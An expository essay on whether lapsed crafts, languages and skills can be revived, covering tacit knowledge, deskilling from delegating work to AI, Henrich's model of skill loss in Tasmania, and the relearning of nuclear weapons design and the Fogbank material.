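# Whether lapsed crafts, languages, skills and institutions can be revived

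## What is lost when a practice stops, and what would make the loss irreversible

Crafts, languages, professional skills and institutions last as long as some people practise them and others learn from those people. When the practice stops, some of the knowledge survives in books, tools and finished objects. The rest is lost when the last practitioners forget it or die. People have revived some lapsed practices, and they still disagree about whether other revivals worked.

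Violin making in Cremona, a town in northern Italy, is one of the disputed cases. Early in the eighteenth century, Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" were looking for ways to strengthen the violin's sound. Some performers supported their work, but it gained general recognition only in the nineteenth century, after both the music and the performance venues had changed, as Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira recount in *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss* (2012). Makers who then wanted to build such violins had to rediscover what the Cremonese masters had known. A lack of financial incentive does not explain the difficulty, since the originals sell at auction for millions of dollars. Modern makers believe they can now reproduce these instruments, but many performers believe they can do so only in part or not at all.

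If people hand a practice such as reading X-rays or drafting laws to AI systems for several decades, it is unclear whether they could take it up again. The proposal to delegate first and deliberate later is much less appealing if nobody can undo the delegation. No such delegation has yet lasted for decades, so the evidence has to come from practices that lapsed in the past and from shorter studies of people who work with AI.

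### Knowledge that people cannot write down

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (1996) written with Graham Spinardi, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on through documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put completely into words, and that perhaps nobody can. Knowledge can be tacit because nobody has bothered to write it down or because writing it down would not work.

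The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A swimmer may not know how she stays afloat, or may be quite mistaken about it, and still swim. Polanyi's explanation is that she relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the swimming as a whole, and that her performance would break down if she turned her full attention to those acts. Recognition works in a similar way. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a suspect's likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others.

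Studying a skill and writing up the results may not be enough to preserve it. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that this can help in training. But a learner who has mastered each act still has to find the knack of combining them. He thought all instruction leaves a gap like this, which pupils close by their own effort. In a living craft, a master can see when a pupil has guessed wrong, but someone learning a dead craft from a manual has nobody to correct the mistake.

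The London School of Economics guide *Tacit Knowledge* quotes Polanyi's conclusion in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an art unused for a generation is "altogether lost". The guide points out that he wavered over what makes the rules of a skill "unspecifiable". He could have meant that people follow the rules without being able to state them, though an investigator might state them later, or, on a stronger reading, that nobody could ever state them. His conclusion about disused arts needs something close to the stronger reading, and even then it goes too far, because it rules out a later generation working the skill out afresh. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention archaeologists who believe they have recaptured the Palaeolithic skill of knapping flint into tools, long after industrial societies lost it.

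Harry Collins, a sociologist who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, thinks the word "tacit" conflates three kinds of knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject, he calls them relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten because of circumstances, such as a laboratory keeping a secret or an expert not realising what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. Anyone who has this knowledge could write it down, at least a piece at a time, and a patient experimenter might rediscover it alone. But if nobody writes it down before the experts die, it is lost as completely as any other knowledge.

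Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that people could in principle make this knowledge explicit too. A correct account of the mechanics would not keep a beginner upright, but a beginner with a bicycle hardly needs one, because every fall immediately shows that the attempt failed. People can plausibly relearn a skill alone when failure is that obvious. This is much less plausible when the effects of a mistake appear years later, or when only a trained person can see them.

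Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still count as good depends on shared standards. He thinks nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some future science of social life might prove him wrong. Language models already weaken this claim somewhat, since they have learned many unwritten conventions of usage from recorded text, although nobody has thereby written those conventions out as rules. The difficulty remains for a person working alone, who may learn every recorded word of a dead language and still have no one to ask whether a remark would have sounded rude.

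Collins insists that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in practice, and that they feel alike to learners, who must spend time with knowledgeable people to acquire any of them. He admits that he confused them in all his earlier writing. So "the craft was tacit" is a poor explanation of why a craft stayed lost. We would want to know how much of it was passed on only by word of mouth, how much was physical skill, and how much depended on customers and colleagues who could recognize good work.

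### Deskilling, never-skilling and the broken chain

When people in a field stop doing the work, three things can happen. Deskilling affects individuals, who lose a skill they no longer use. Never-skilling affects a cohort of newcomers, who do not acquire the skill because a machine does the work that would have taught them. A broken chain of transmission affects a whole population, when nobody is left to learn from.

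Suppose a country's hospitals give all X-ray reading to AI. After five years the radiologists are rusty, and some retraining might restore their skill. After twenty years the younger half of the profession has never read an image unaided. They have no skill to refresh, but older colleagues could still teach them. After fifty or sixty years the last person who ever did the work has died. The images, textbooks and machines may all be in perfect order, but nobody with experience is left to supervise a student. The country has "lost the skill" at all three points, but recovering it would take a different kind of effort at each.

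The passing on of a skill can also weaken without stopping. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and later have exactly that expert's level of skill. When machines take over more beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices go to work for weaker experts instead. Output rises at first, but later growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because fewer people have learned from the best experts. This is a theoretical result, and Ide says that direct evidence of such reshuffling is scarce. It is still a reason to distrust headcounts, since a profession may look fully staffed while its members pass on less skill.

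Writers on tacit knowledge have mostly guessed at how long a practice can go unused before it can no longer be passed on. Polanyi wrote of one generation, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, thinking of weapons design, suggested perhaps two. Both figures amount to a working life plus a margin, and neither is based on a measurement.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The loss of a practice can be more or less reversible. Some practices cannot be recovered at all, such as a language whose speakers left no writing, recordings or related language. Others can be recovered only at great expense or after a long delay, as American engineers found with Fogbank, a classified warhead material that they had stopped producing. Some return only in altered form, as spoken Hebrew did, and some return in full, as when a surgeon comes back after a few months' leave. These categories overlap, since a revival can be both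 expensive and altered. It is also hard to establish that a revival is impossible, because a hundred years of failed attempts show only that nobody managed it with the means and motivation they had.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) asks how a state that has given up nuclear weapons could make that step as hard as possible to reverse. His answer is to dismantle the whole system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and to let the tacit knowledge erode. Keeping a practice recoverable would therefore mean preserving these same things. Meanings are easy to overlook, but people who are able to restart a practice might never do so if nobody remembers why it was worth doing.

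Whether a recovery has succeeded also depends on what people wanted back. Recovering the function means getting the same output again, such as bread, sharp flint blades or ships that reach the right island. Recovering the practice means that people once more produce the output with the same understanding of what they are doing. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the practice cannot be recovered by simple copying, because no sufficient set of instructions exists to copy from. Relearning is therefore not necessarily easier than the first learning was, and may take a long time. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to inventing the thing again. They grant that revivers have some advantages, since earlier success gives an idea of how hard the task is and neighbouring trades may have kept some of the relevant skills alive.

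Even a successful revival leaves doubt about whether the original practice has been recovered. A modern knapper's blade may match an ancient one in every respect an archaeologist can check, but there are still limits to how well anyone can tell whether the two makers worked in the same way. With Cremonese violins, players and makers also disagree about whether modern instruments do what the old ones did.

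Unbroken continuity is a separate loss, and no revival can restore it. If a choir sings the same service every evening for five centuries and then stops for thirty years, its successors may sing every note correctly, but they will still have restarted the practice. Whether that matters depends on why people valued the choir. Few people would care about a bakery's lineage if its bread was good, but a religious order might value its lineage above almost everything else.

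Delegation to AI differs from most historical lapses because the output continues after people stop doing the work themselves. When the Cremonese workshops declined, the supply of new Cremonese violins declined with them. A task handed to a machine still gets done, so there is no shortage to alert anyone that the human practice has lapsed.

A machine can keep a practice's function going without recording how people did the work. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued roughly that if a machine can simulate what a skilled person does, and its program translates into English sentences, then sentences can express what the person tacitly knew (1968). But according to LSE's guide, similar outputs need not have similar causes. A mechanical watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, yet taking one apart teaches very little about the other. Fodor's premise about translation is also harder to defend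 for modern AI systems, which learn from examples, because nobody can yet turn most of what they have learned into sentences.

### Routes back, and what to ask of each case

People can recover a lapsed practice, or its benefits, in four ways. In resumption, former practitioners start again. In reintroduction, people learn the practice from another community that never stopped. In reconstruction, no practitioners remain, and the revivers work from records, objects and experiment, as the flint knappers did. In replacement, people use a new practice to serve the old one's purpose, as when a sailor who cannot steer by the stars uses a satellite receiver. These options stop being possible at different times. Resumption is possible only within living memory, whereas reconstruction can remain possible for centuries if the objects survive.

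Deep-sea navigation was reintroduced to Hawaii from Micronesia. Te Ara records that the double-hulled canoe *Hōkūleʻa* sailed to Tahiti and back in 1976, guided by Mau Piailug, a traditional navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal. By the end of the century, according to BBC's *Polynesian navigators revive a skill that was nearly lost*, he was the only man alive with a complete grasp of the skill, and he had taken on apprentices from outside his own island. One of the new navigators, Jacko Thatcher, told the BBC that a navigator must know the rising and setting points of 66 stars. Anyone could copy out that list, but he also described becoming attuned to changes in the wind and waves and to the passage of birds, until the canoe itself becomes an instrument. To learn this, the apprentices went to sea with somebody who could already do it.

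To compare a canoe voyage with a language or a parliament, one needs the same few facts about each:

- How long was the gap?
- What survived it: people, records, objects, or a related practice elsewhere?
- Who restarted the practice?
- What came back: the function, the practice, or something new under the old name?

Voyaging in Hawaii had lapsed for a long time, but a related practice survived in Micronesia, and a voyaging society restarted the work with a teacher from there. The canoe arrived, so the function certainly returned. But the Hawaiians learned a Micronesian tradition, so it would be rash to call it the practice of their own ancestors. Stradivari's violins survived, along with some of his notes and moulds. Later makers restarted the work from these, and after two centuries people still dispute whether theirs is the same practice.

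Recorded cases are not a fair sample of lost practices. A craft that left no objects and no written mention is missing from every list of lost crafts, and it is also among the hardest to recover, so counting only the known losses makes recovery look more common than it has been. Publicity adds to this bias, because reporters cover a canoe reaching Tahiti but not a village that gives up on reviving a dance after two winters. There is also some bias in the other direction, since offices, workshops and hospitals must often have dropped a routine for a few years and resumed it without trouble, and hardly anyone writes that down. Famous cases can therefore show that a certain kind of recovery is possible, but they are little help in estimating how often attempts succeed, which requires a count of the failures too.

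## A model of skill loss in shrinking populations, and the dispute over Tasmania

A population can lose a skill over generations while still practising it, if most learners end up a little worse than their teachers and too few end up better. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this process mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans reached them in the eighteenth century. He argued that rising seas had cut them off from mainland Australia and left too few people learning from one another. Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of that explanation, including whether the Tasmanians lost much at all. The model could still correctly describe how skills decay even if it doesn't explain what happened in Tasmania.

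### How the model works

The model has N people, each with some level of a skill such as making nets or straightening arrow shafts. In every round, which may be a season or a generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. N counts only people who might learn the skill from one another, so it is smaller than the whole population, but it can be larger than any one band if neighbouring bands mix.

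Copying is imperfect because learners see what the master does and have to guess the rest. The most common result falls short of the master's skill by an amount α (alpha). Learners guess differently, and β (beta) measures how widely their results scatter. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The long tail raises the average above the most common result, so the average shortfall is α − 0.577β. A few learners in the tail surpass the master, through luck or a successful experiment, and everyone copies the best of them in the next round.

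Whether the population keeps up depends on how exceptional its best member is. Among N people whose skills follow this curve, the best is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The mean gains that lead and loses the copying shortfall, so in each round it changes by

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves only if N is larger than the threshold

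N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

The values of α in this table are made up for illustration, and β is 1 throughout.

| | α | N* | Change per round, N = 4,000 | Change per round, N = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder skill | 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Simpler skill | 6 | about 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |

For the harder skill, the average copy falls 7.42 short of the master whatever the population size. Among 4,000 people the master is 8.29 above average, which more than makes up for that shortfall. Among 800 the master is only 6.68 above average, so skill declines. With α at 8, about one learner in 3,000 equals or beats the master. The chance that at least one learner does so is about 74% among 4,000 and about 24% among 800.

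Hard skills are therefore lost first, while simpler ones can keep improving in the same shrunken population. Difficulty also matters much more than population size. Each extra unit of α/β multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7, whereas halving the population lowers the change per round by only 0.69β.

The decline would be easy to miss. In the example, 800 people practise the harder skill throughout, yet after about nine rounds the best of them is no better than the average practitioner was at the start. Copying losses also make revival difficult. A gifted person may reinvent a lost technique, but later learners will lose it again if N is still below the threshold. Ide's model of apprenticeship leaves out these losses.

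The model predicts whether a skill will improve or decline, but not how long a declining skill will take to become useless. Mesoudi notes in the programming tutorial *Model 9* that average skill in the model rises or falls at a steady rate for ever, with no floor at zero and no ceiling.

### The Tasmanian record

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably by walking across a land bridge that the sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich reports that by the time European ships arrived, the islanders' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the 200-kilometre strait had almost all the same tools, plus hundreds of more specialized ones, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, many kinds of nets and sewn bark canoes.

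The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills comes from excavation. Their small toolkit is not enough to show loss, because some tools may never have existed there, and Henrich himself describes many of the missing items as lost "or never developed". Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish may once have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones were becoming scarcer by 5,000 years ago and had disappeared all over the island by 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors wrote that the islanders were disgusted at the thought of eating fish.

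Over the same millennia, Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer, and their makers fetched stone from farther away. Unlike a general collapse, the model can explain this improvement, because simple skills may improve in a population too small to maintain hard ones.

To estimate N, Henrich starts from a figure of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excludes children and allows for men and women doing different work, which leaves about 1,000 potential learners of any one skill. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new practices, leaves 800. He says his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. He had no measured values of α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so he could compare only the model's broad pattern with the record.

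Henrich mentions other islands where something similar may have happened. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islanders who no longer built seagoing canoes, although their ancestors had surely arrived in them and raw materials were plentiful. People in the Banks Islands had gone without canoes for a time but were building them again by the middle of the nineteenth century. The new canoes were cruder and could not travel beyond the local islands. Henrich grants that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular model, but if the account is right, it describes a partial recovery.

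### Whether the Tasmanians lost skills or stopped needing them

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) accept bone points as the only documented loss. These were easy to make, because the maker only had to break a long bone and rub the broken end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and made shell necklaces, all of which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. If that ranking is right, Tasmanians gave up an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

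This objection has not been fully answered. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), a reply by Henrich and eight co-authors, including Boyd, leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and remarks only that one should consider the whole set of techniques to which a bone tool belonged. Henrich had suggested in 2004 that this set may have included making cold-weather clothing. Wear on ancient bone tools indicates that people used some of them for this purpose, so losing the tools may have meant losing warm clothes as well. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on garments, which archaeologists have not found, rather than on the objects they have found.

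Other critics think the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that their tools were sufficient for their tasks, and that skills more likely disappear when people change their technology or their way of getting food. Archaeologists had already argued that fish may not have been worth catching where seals and mutton birds were available, and that grease and ochre on the skin may have protected people better than clothing did. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, add that the islanders' diet had plenty of protein but too little carbohydrate, so lean fish would have supplied little of what they lacked.

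Henrich replied by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. It lies ten degrees farther south than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish in a cold maritime climate. They fished with baited lines, spears and nets, hunted with bows and harpoons, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. One of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. If conditions like Tasmania's made such equipment pointless, the Fuegians should have dropped it too. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with peoples to the north, which fits his theory. In a separate response to Read, Henrich also disputed Read's analysis of foragers' toolkits and offered an alternative.

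The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a cold coast makes fishing or bone tools useless, but it works less well for clothing. In a comment published with Andersson and Read's article, Ian Gilligan, who has studied Tasmanian clothing, points out that Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania. He adds that people without the clothes they need die of cold within hours, whereas the Tasmanians survived for millennia. Timothy Taylor, in another comment, cites European reports of the islanders' good health and thinks they chose to depend on fewer possessions.

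The archaeologist Bassett argued in 2004 that the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have arrived inside seals that people butchered, rather than through fishing, because their sizes and species match the contents of seals' guts. Henrich answers that seal bones continue up to European times while the fish bones stop. He also says that if the Tasmanians never fished, their failure to start is just as puzzling, since people across the strait fished in many ways. The point about the seal bones has some force. But if Bassett is right, the fish bones are no longer evidence that anyone lost a skill, since people who never fished could not have forgotten how.

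It is also uncertain whether N ever fell. The explanation requires Ice Age Tasmanians to have been learning from people farther north before the sea rose, and according to Gilligan, Henrich has conceded that it fails without such contact. In his comment on Andersson and Read, Krist Vaesen notes that archaeologists have never found Tasmanian materials such as Darwin glass at mainland sites of that period. Their absence is weak evidence against contact, since techniques can spread without them and much of the land where the two populations would have met is now under water. But nobody has produced positive evidence of contact either.

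The Tasmanians stopped making at least one kind of tool and did not resume for more than three thousand years. The record does not show whether they were unable to or did not want to.

### Objections to the model itself

Henrich assumed that thousands of people could all find and copy the single best practitioner. This is unrealistic, but he chose it because it favours keeping the skill. If skill can decline even when everyone learns from the best, it should decline more readily when people learn from someone less skilled. Vaesen and colleagues object that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill when learners copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour.

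Henrich had already extended the model to include learning from parents. Suppose learners copy the best person a share p of the time and a parent otherwise. The change per round then shrinks to p times its former size, but N* stays the same. This result rests on the generous assumption that children copy their parents with no average loss of skill. If they lost some, N* would be higher. Henrich and colleagues also cite fieldwork suggesting that people learn first from their parents and later from experts. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from prestigious shamans.

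The evidence for this later stage of learning is good enough that learning only from parents looks like an extreme case. In any case, the objection gives no reassurance that skills won't be lost. Michael O'Brien and Alexander Bentley, commenting on Andersson and Read, note that when learners are less selective about whom they copy, skill in the model can still decline but no longer improves.

People may also respond to a decline. Vaesen and colleagues point out that skill depends heavily on practice, so a population that has lost its best teachers could train for longer. It could also accept worse results, since a village whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 has little reason to stop using nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools depend on a single critical part, so forgetting how to make something like a bowstring leaves people with a useless bow rather than a slightly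 worse one. Which description fits better presumably varies from craft to craft.

Andersson and Read point out that the model treats a skill as equally hard to learn however badly people perform it, whereas a cruder version of a tool is often easier to copy. The decline might then stop once people reached a version simple enough for a population of their size to maintain. They also note that a fall in population matters only for skills near the limit of what the population can support. For example, a fall from 20,000 people to 5,000 would not harm a skill that needs only 20.

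### Comparisons between societies

If the model describes a major influence on technology, larger populations should generally have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found the expected link. Farmers and herders seem to fit the prediction better than foragers do. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that several surveys of hunter-gatherers have found that risk, such as the danger of food running out, predicts toolkits better than population density does. It also quotes an earlier conclusion by Collard and co-authors that more than two-thirds of the tests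 do not support the population-size hypothesis.

Henrich and colleagues reply that some of the negative studies reuse the same or very similar data, and that one contains no test. Their main objection is that a census does not measure N, because people also learn from neighbouring groups. That is a fair criticism, but the theory is hard to test until somebody measures those contacts. Contact with neighbours also does not easily explain one of Andersson and Read's examples, the Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland, an isolated group of about 400 Inuit who made a harpoon with 36 parts. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit tools to the demands of the environment.

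The dispute arises partly because researchers measure different things. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, note that some models define complexity by how inaccurately people copy a trait, and others by how many elements it has. The comparisons of toolkits mostly count parts, whereas α represents difficulty. Andersson and Read mention the round stone beads of Khambhat in India, which are about as simple as an object can be but exceptionally hard to make.

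It seems safest to treat population size as one influence among several, as Mesoudi does and as Andersson and Read do. Mesoudi adds that recent work has shifted its focus from the number of people to the networks through which they learn.

### Laboratory groups

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can control the number of learners. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) asked people to draw either an arrowhead or a fishing net. The arrowhead earned a lower but more certain score, while the net was harder to draw but could earn more. Participants worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could consult the previous round's results. Andersson and Read report that larger groups were more likely to keep the net, and also more likely to keep both designs. Henrich and colleagues stress that small groups were much more likely to switch to the arrowhead and permanently lose the net.

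Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) compared single learners with groups of five, giving each "generation" access to the work of the one before. After several generations, the groups of five performed better. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) found the same with groups of three. Caldwell and Millen (2010) had found no effect of group size when groups of one to three people made paper aeroplanes and measured how far they flew, possibly because paper aeroplanes are easy to copy.

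Andersson and Read doubt that these experiments test the process Henrich described. A group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include someone who remembers the net, even if nobody learns from anybody else. They also point out that performance in the Derex experiment was worse in groups of 16 than in groups of 8. Derex and colleagues answered that they would expect group size to matter mainly because a larger group has more chances of including someone who remembers. That seems right for keeping a skill alive, since one such person may be enough to teach the others.

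The experiments' small scale is a bigger limitation. The groups had at most 16 members, while the thresholds in dispute run to hundreds or thousands. Andersson and Read cite a model by Andersson and Törnberg in which population size has a large effect below about 15 people and a rapidly diminishing one above that. If that model is right, experimenters have been working in the range where the effect is strongest.

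### What the model leaves out

Henrich's model leaves out protections that most modern practices have. His learners watch and imitate, whereas a teacher can correct a wrong guess before it becomes a habit, which should reduce α. Written records and surviving objects also give learners something better to aim at than the best living practitioner, although, as Polanyi argued, a description conveys only part of a skill.

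Specialization has mixed effects. A trade with 50 members has only 50 possible masters, however large the country, but each member practises far more than an occasional user would. Vaesen and colleagues expect specialization to raise complexity overall, while Andersson and Read think every specialist group must still be large enough to sustain its own skill. For a modern profession, the relevant N is the number of people learning and doing the work, which can fall steeply while the national population grows.

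The model also does not cover a practice that stops completely. With one learner left, the formula gives a loss of α − 0.577β per round, but with none left the logarithm is undefined and there is no average skill to calculate. A practice can stop without generations of poor copying, as when an epidemic among the Polar Inuit killed the people who knew how to build kayaks. It can also stop because everybody gives it up at once, and the model does not describe how the former practitioners then forget their skills.

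After European contact, Tongans completely lost a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Henrich and colleagues describe how people have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered old specimen in a museum collection. Bell (2015) studied the women who were learning it and found that their skills followed a Gumbel distribution. His estimates of α and β imply that the technique could plausibly decline again if the instructors are not skilled enough. Tonga still had traditional weavers, so the revivers only had to recover one technique rather than the whole craft.

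## Weapons and industrial know-how after a gap in production

Governments that stop making a warhead or a submarine usually keep the drawings and files, and they can spend far more on a revival than the weavers of Tonga can. Even so, in the best-recorded cases they restarted production late and over budget, and the people in charge had mostly expected less trouble. These cases suggest that documents alone are not enough to restore a lapsed practice.

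### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In a 1995 newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the ability to turn nuclear physics into a working weapon could disappear, though they expected the physics itself to survive anything short of a social catastrophe. They called the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is in the textbooks, largely wrong.

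They argue that written instructions have limits, which experienced designers make up for with judgement. People acquire this judgement only by doing the work beside others who have done it. If the work stopped for long enough, the judgement would be lost when the last people who had it died, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the weapon even if it had the complete files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed more than 40 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, to find out how much the work depends on judgement. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that every program was an approximation and that it took experience to know when to trust one. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer with the right training in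 physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70. That is a tiny group by the standards of Henrich's model, although the designers had teachers, records and tests to correct their mistakes.

Factory workers also used judgement. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documents were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and people in the plants learned to supply what was missing. When a part arrived with a scratch, plant staff asked the laboratory whether it mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

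Part of the evidence that judgement needs practice comes from a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Older staff recalled that people came to trust their calculations more and more during the pause, especially after some of the senior designers left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

### What the later national programmes had to reinvent

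If written records were sufficient, a country with a good description of another country's bomb should have been able to build one much faster than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates needed to check this.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Personal contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
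| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Americans had also underestimated the work. An early plan for Los Alamos called for 43 people, including secretaries, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering rather than physics.

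Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. But none of them had seen every part of the project, and they could not work out how to make the finished product just from knowing what it should be like. By 1952 more than 1,000 people were doing the British weapons work, and the result differed from the design they had meant to copy.

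Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is a test of whether buying equipment can make up for a lack of skilled people. By the 1980s, governments could buy computers and specialized machines that the early nuclear programmes had had to build, and Iraq bought a great deal of equipment. It also searched the published literature thoroughly. The programme began in the mid-1970s but had not succeeded by 1991, and one assessment identified a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 also contributed to the delay by forcing the programme onto a harder route.

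The dates in the table are imperfect evidence because every country on the list also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more labour than the design, and some pursued the goal with more urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how long the design work takes by itself. They also report that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their thesis. Livermore's first tests failed, although it had access to Los Alamos's documents and the two laboratories belonged to the same government. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are not good evidence for tacit knowledge.

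### How far the authors qualify the argument, and what critics add

The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on testing and the argument helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter. Simpler designs tolerate larger errors, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that somebody might build a crude weapon with much less skill.

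MacKenzie and Spinardi grant that a state reviving nuclear weapons would have considerable advantages. During the Second World War neither the German nor the Soviet government was sure enough that a bomb was possible to commit resources comparable to those of the United States, and no later government would have that doubt. The nuclear power industry would also have kept some of the skills alive. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, because its loss would slow a rearming state down, perhaps by enough for other states to notice in time. The evidence supports this claim much better than the stronger one that "uninvention" suggests.

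Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, prefers a "transactional" view of tacit knowledge, in which it exists in the dealings between people and groups, to the view that it is a stock designers carry in their heads. If he is right, counting surviving experts is a poor way to measure what knowledge remains. An organisation could lose the knowledge by splitting up its experts, even if it kept them all, or preserve it while gradually replacing every one of them. Gradual replacement could therefore maintain a practice, but it would not help after a complete stop, when newcomers would have no dealings to join.

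The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so its laboratories have since had to work without the experience that the designers called crucial. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how new experimental and computing facilities helped the laboratories recruit and train another generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers at both laboratories told its author that the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, which the new programme builds and tests as explosions once did. The physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin have disputed this argument.

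The laboratories' experience goes against any prediction that the craft would wither as soon as testing ended. But it does not fairly test the uninvention argument, because the experts found a substitute for the practice they had lost. The new generation's judgement is also hard to assess, since the best check would be the kind of test that they no longer conduct. The pause of 1958 is a reason not to take their confidence as proof. When 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss its future, one worried that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to vouch for untested weapons.

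### Fogbank

The Fogbank case concerns manufacturing rather than design. American plants had made this material in the 1980s, and in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76 warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, and workers had dismantled everything except a small pilot plant.

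NNSA recognized the danger at the start and made a sensible plan to build the new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. It failed to carry out most of this plan. The factory opened about a year late, partly because skill in managing such projects had lapsed too. It was the first new manufacturing building at its site in 30 years, and the people in charge had little recent experience of similar work. NNSA funded work in the pilot plant until 2003, when it moved the money to other programmes, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than it had planned. It dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that this kind of reasoning is often wrong.

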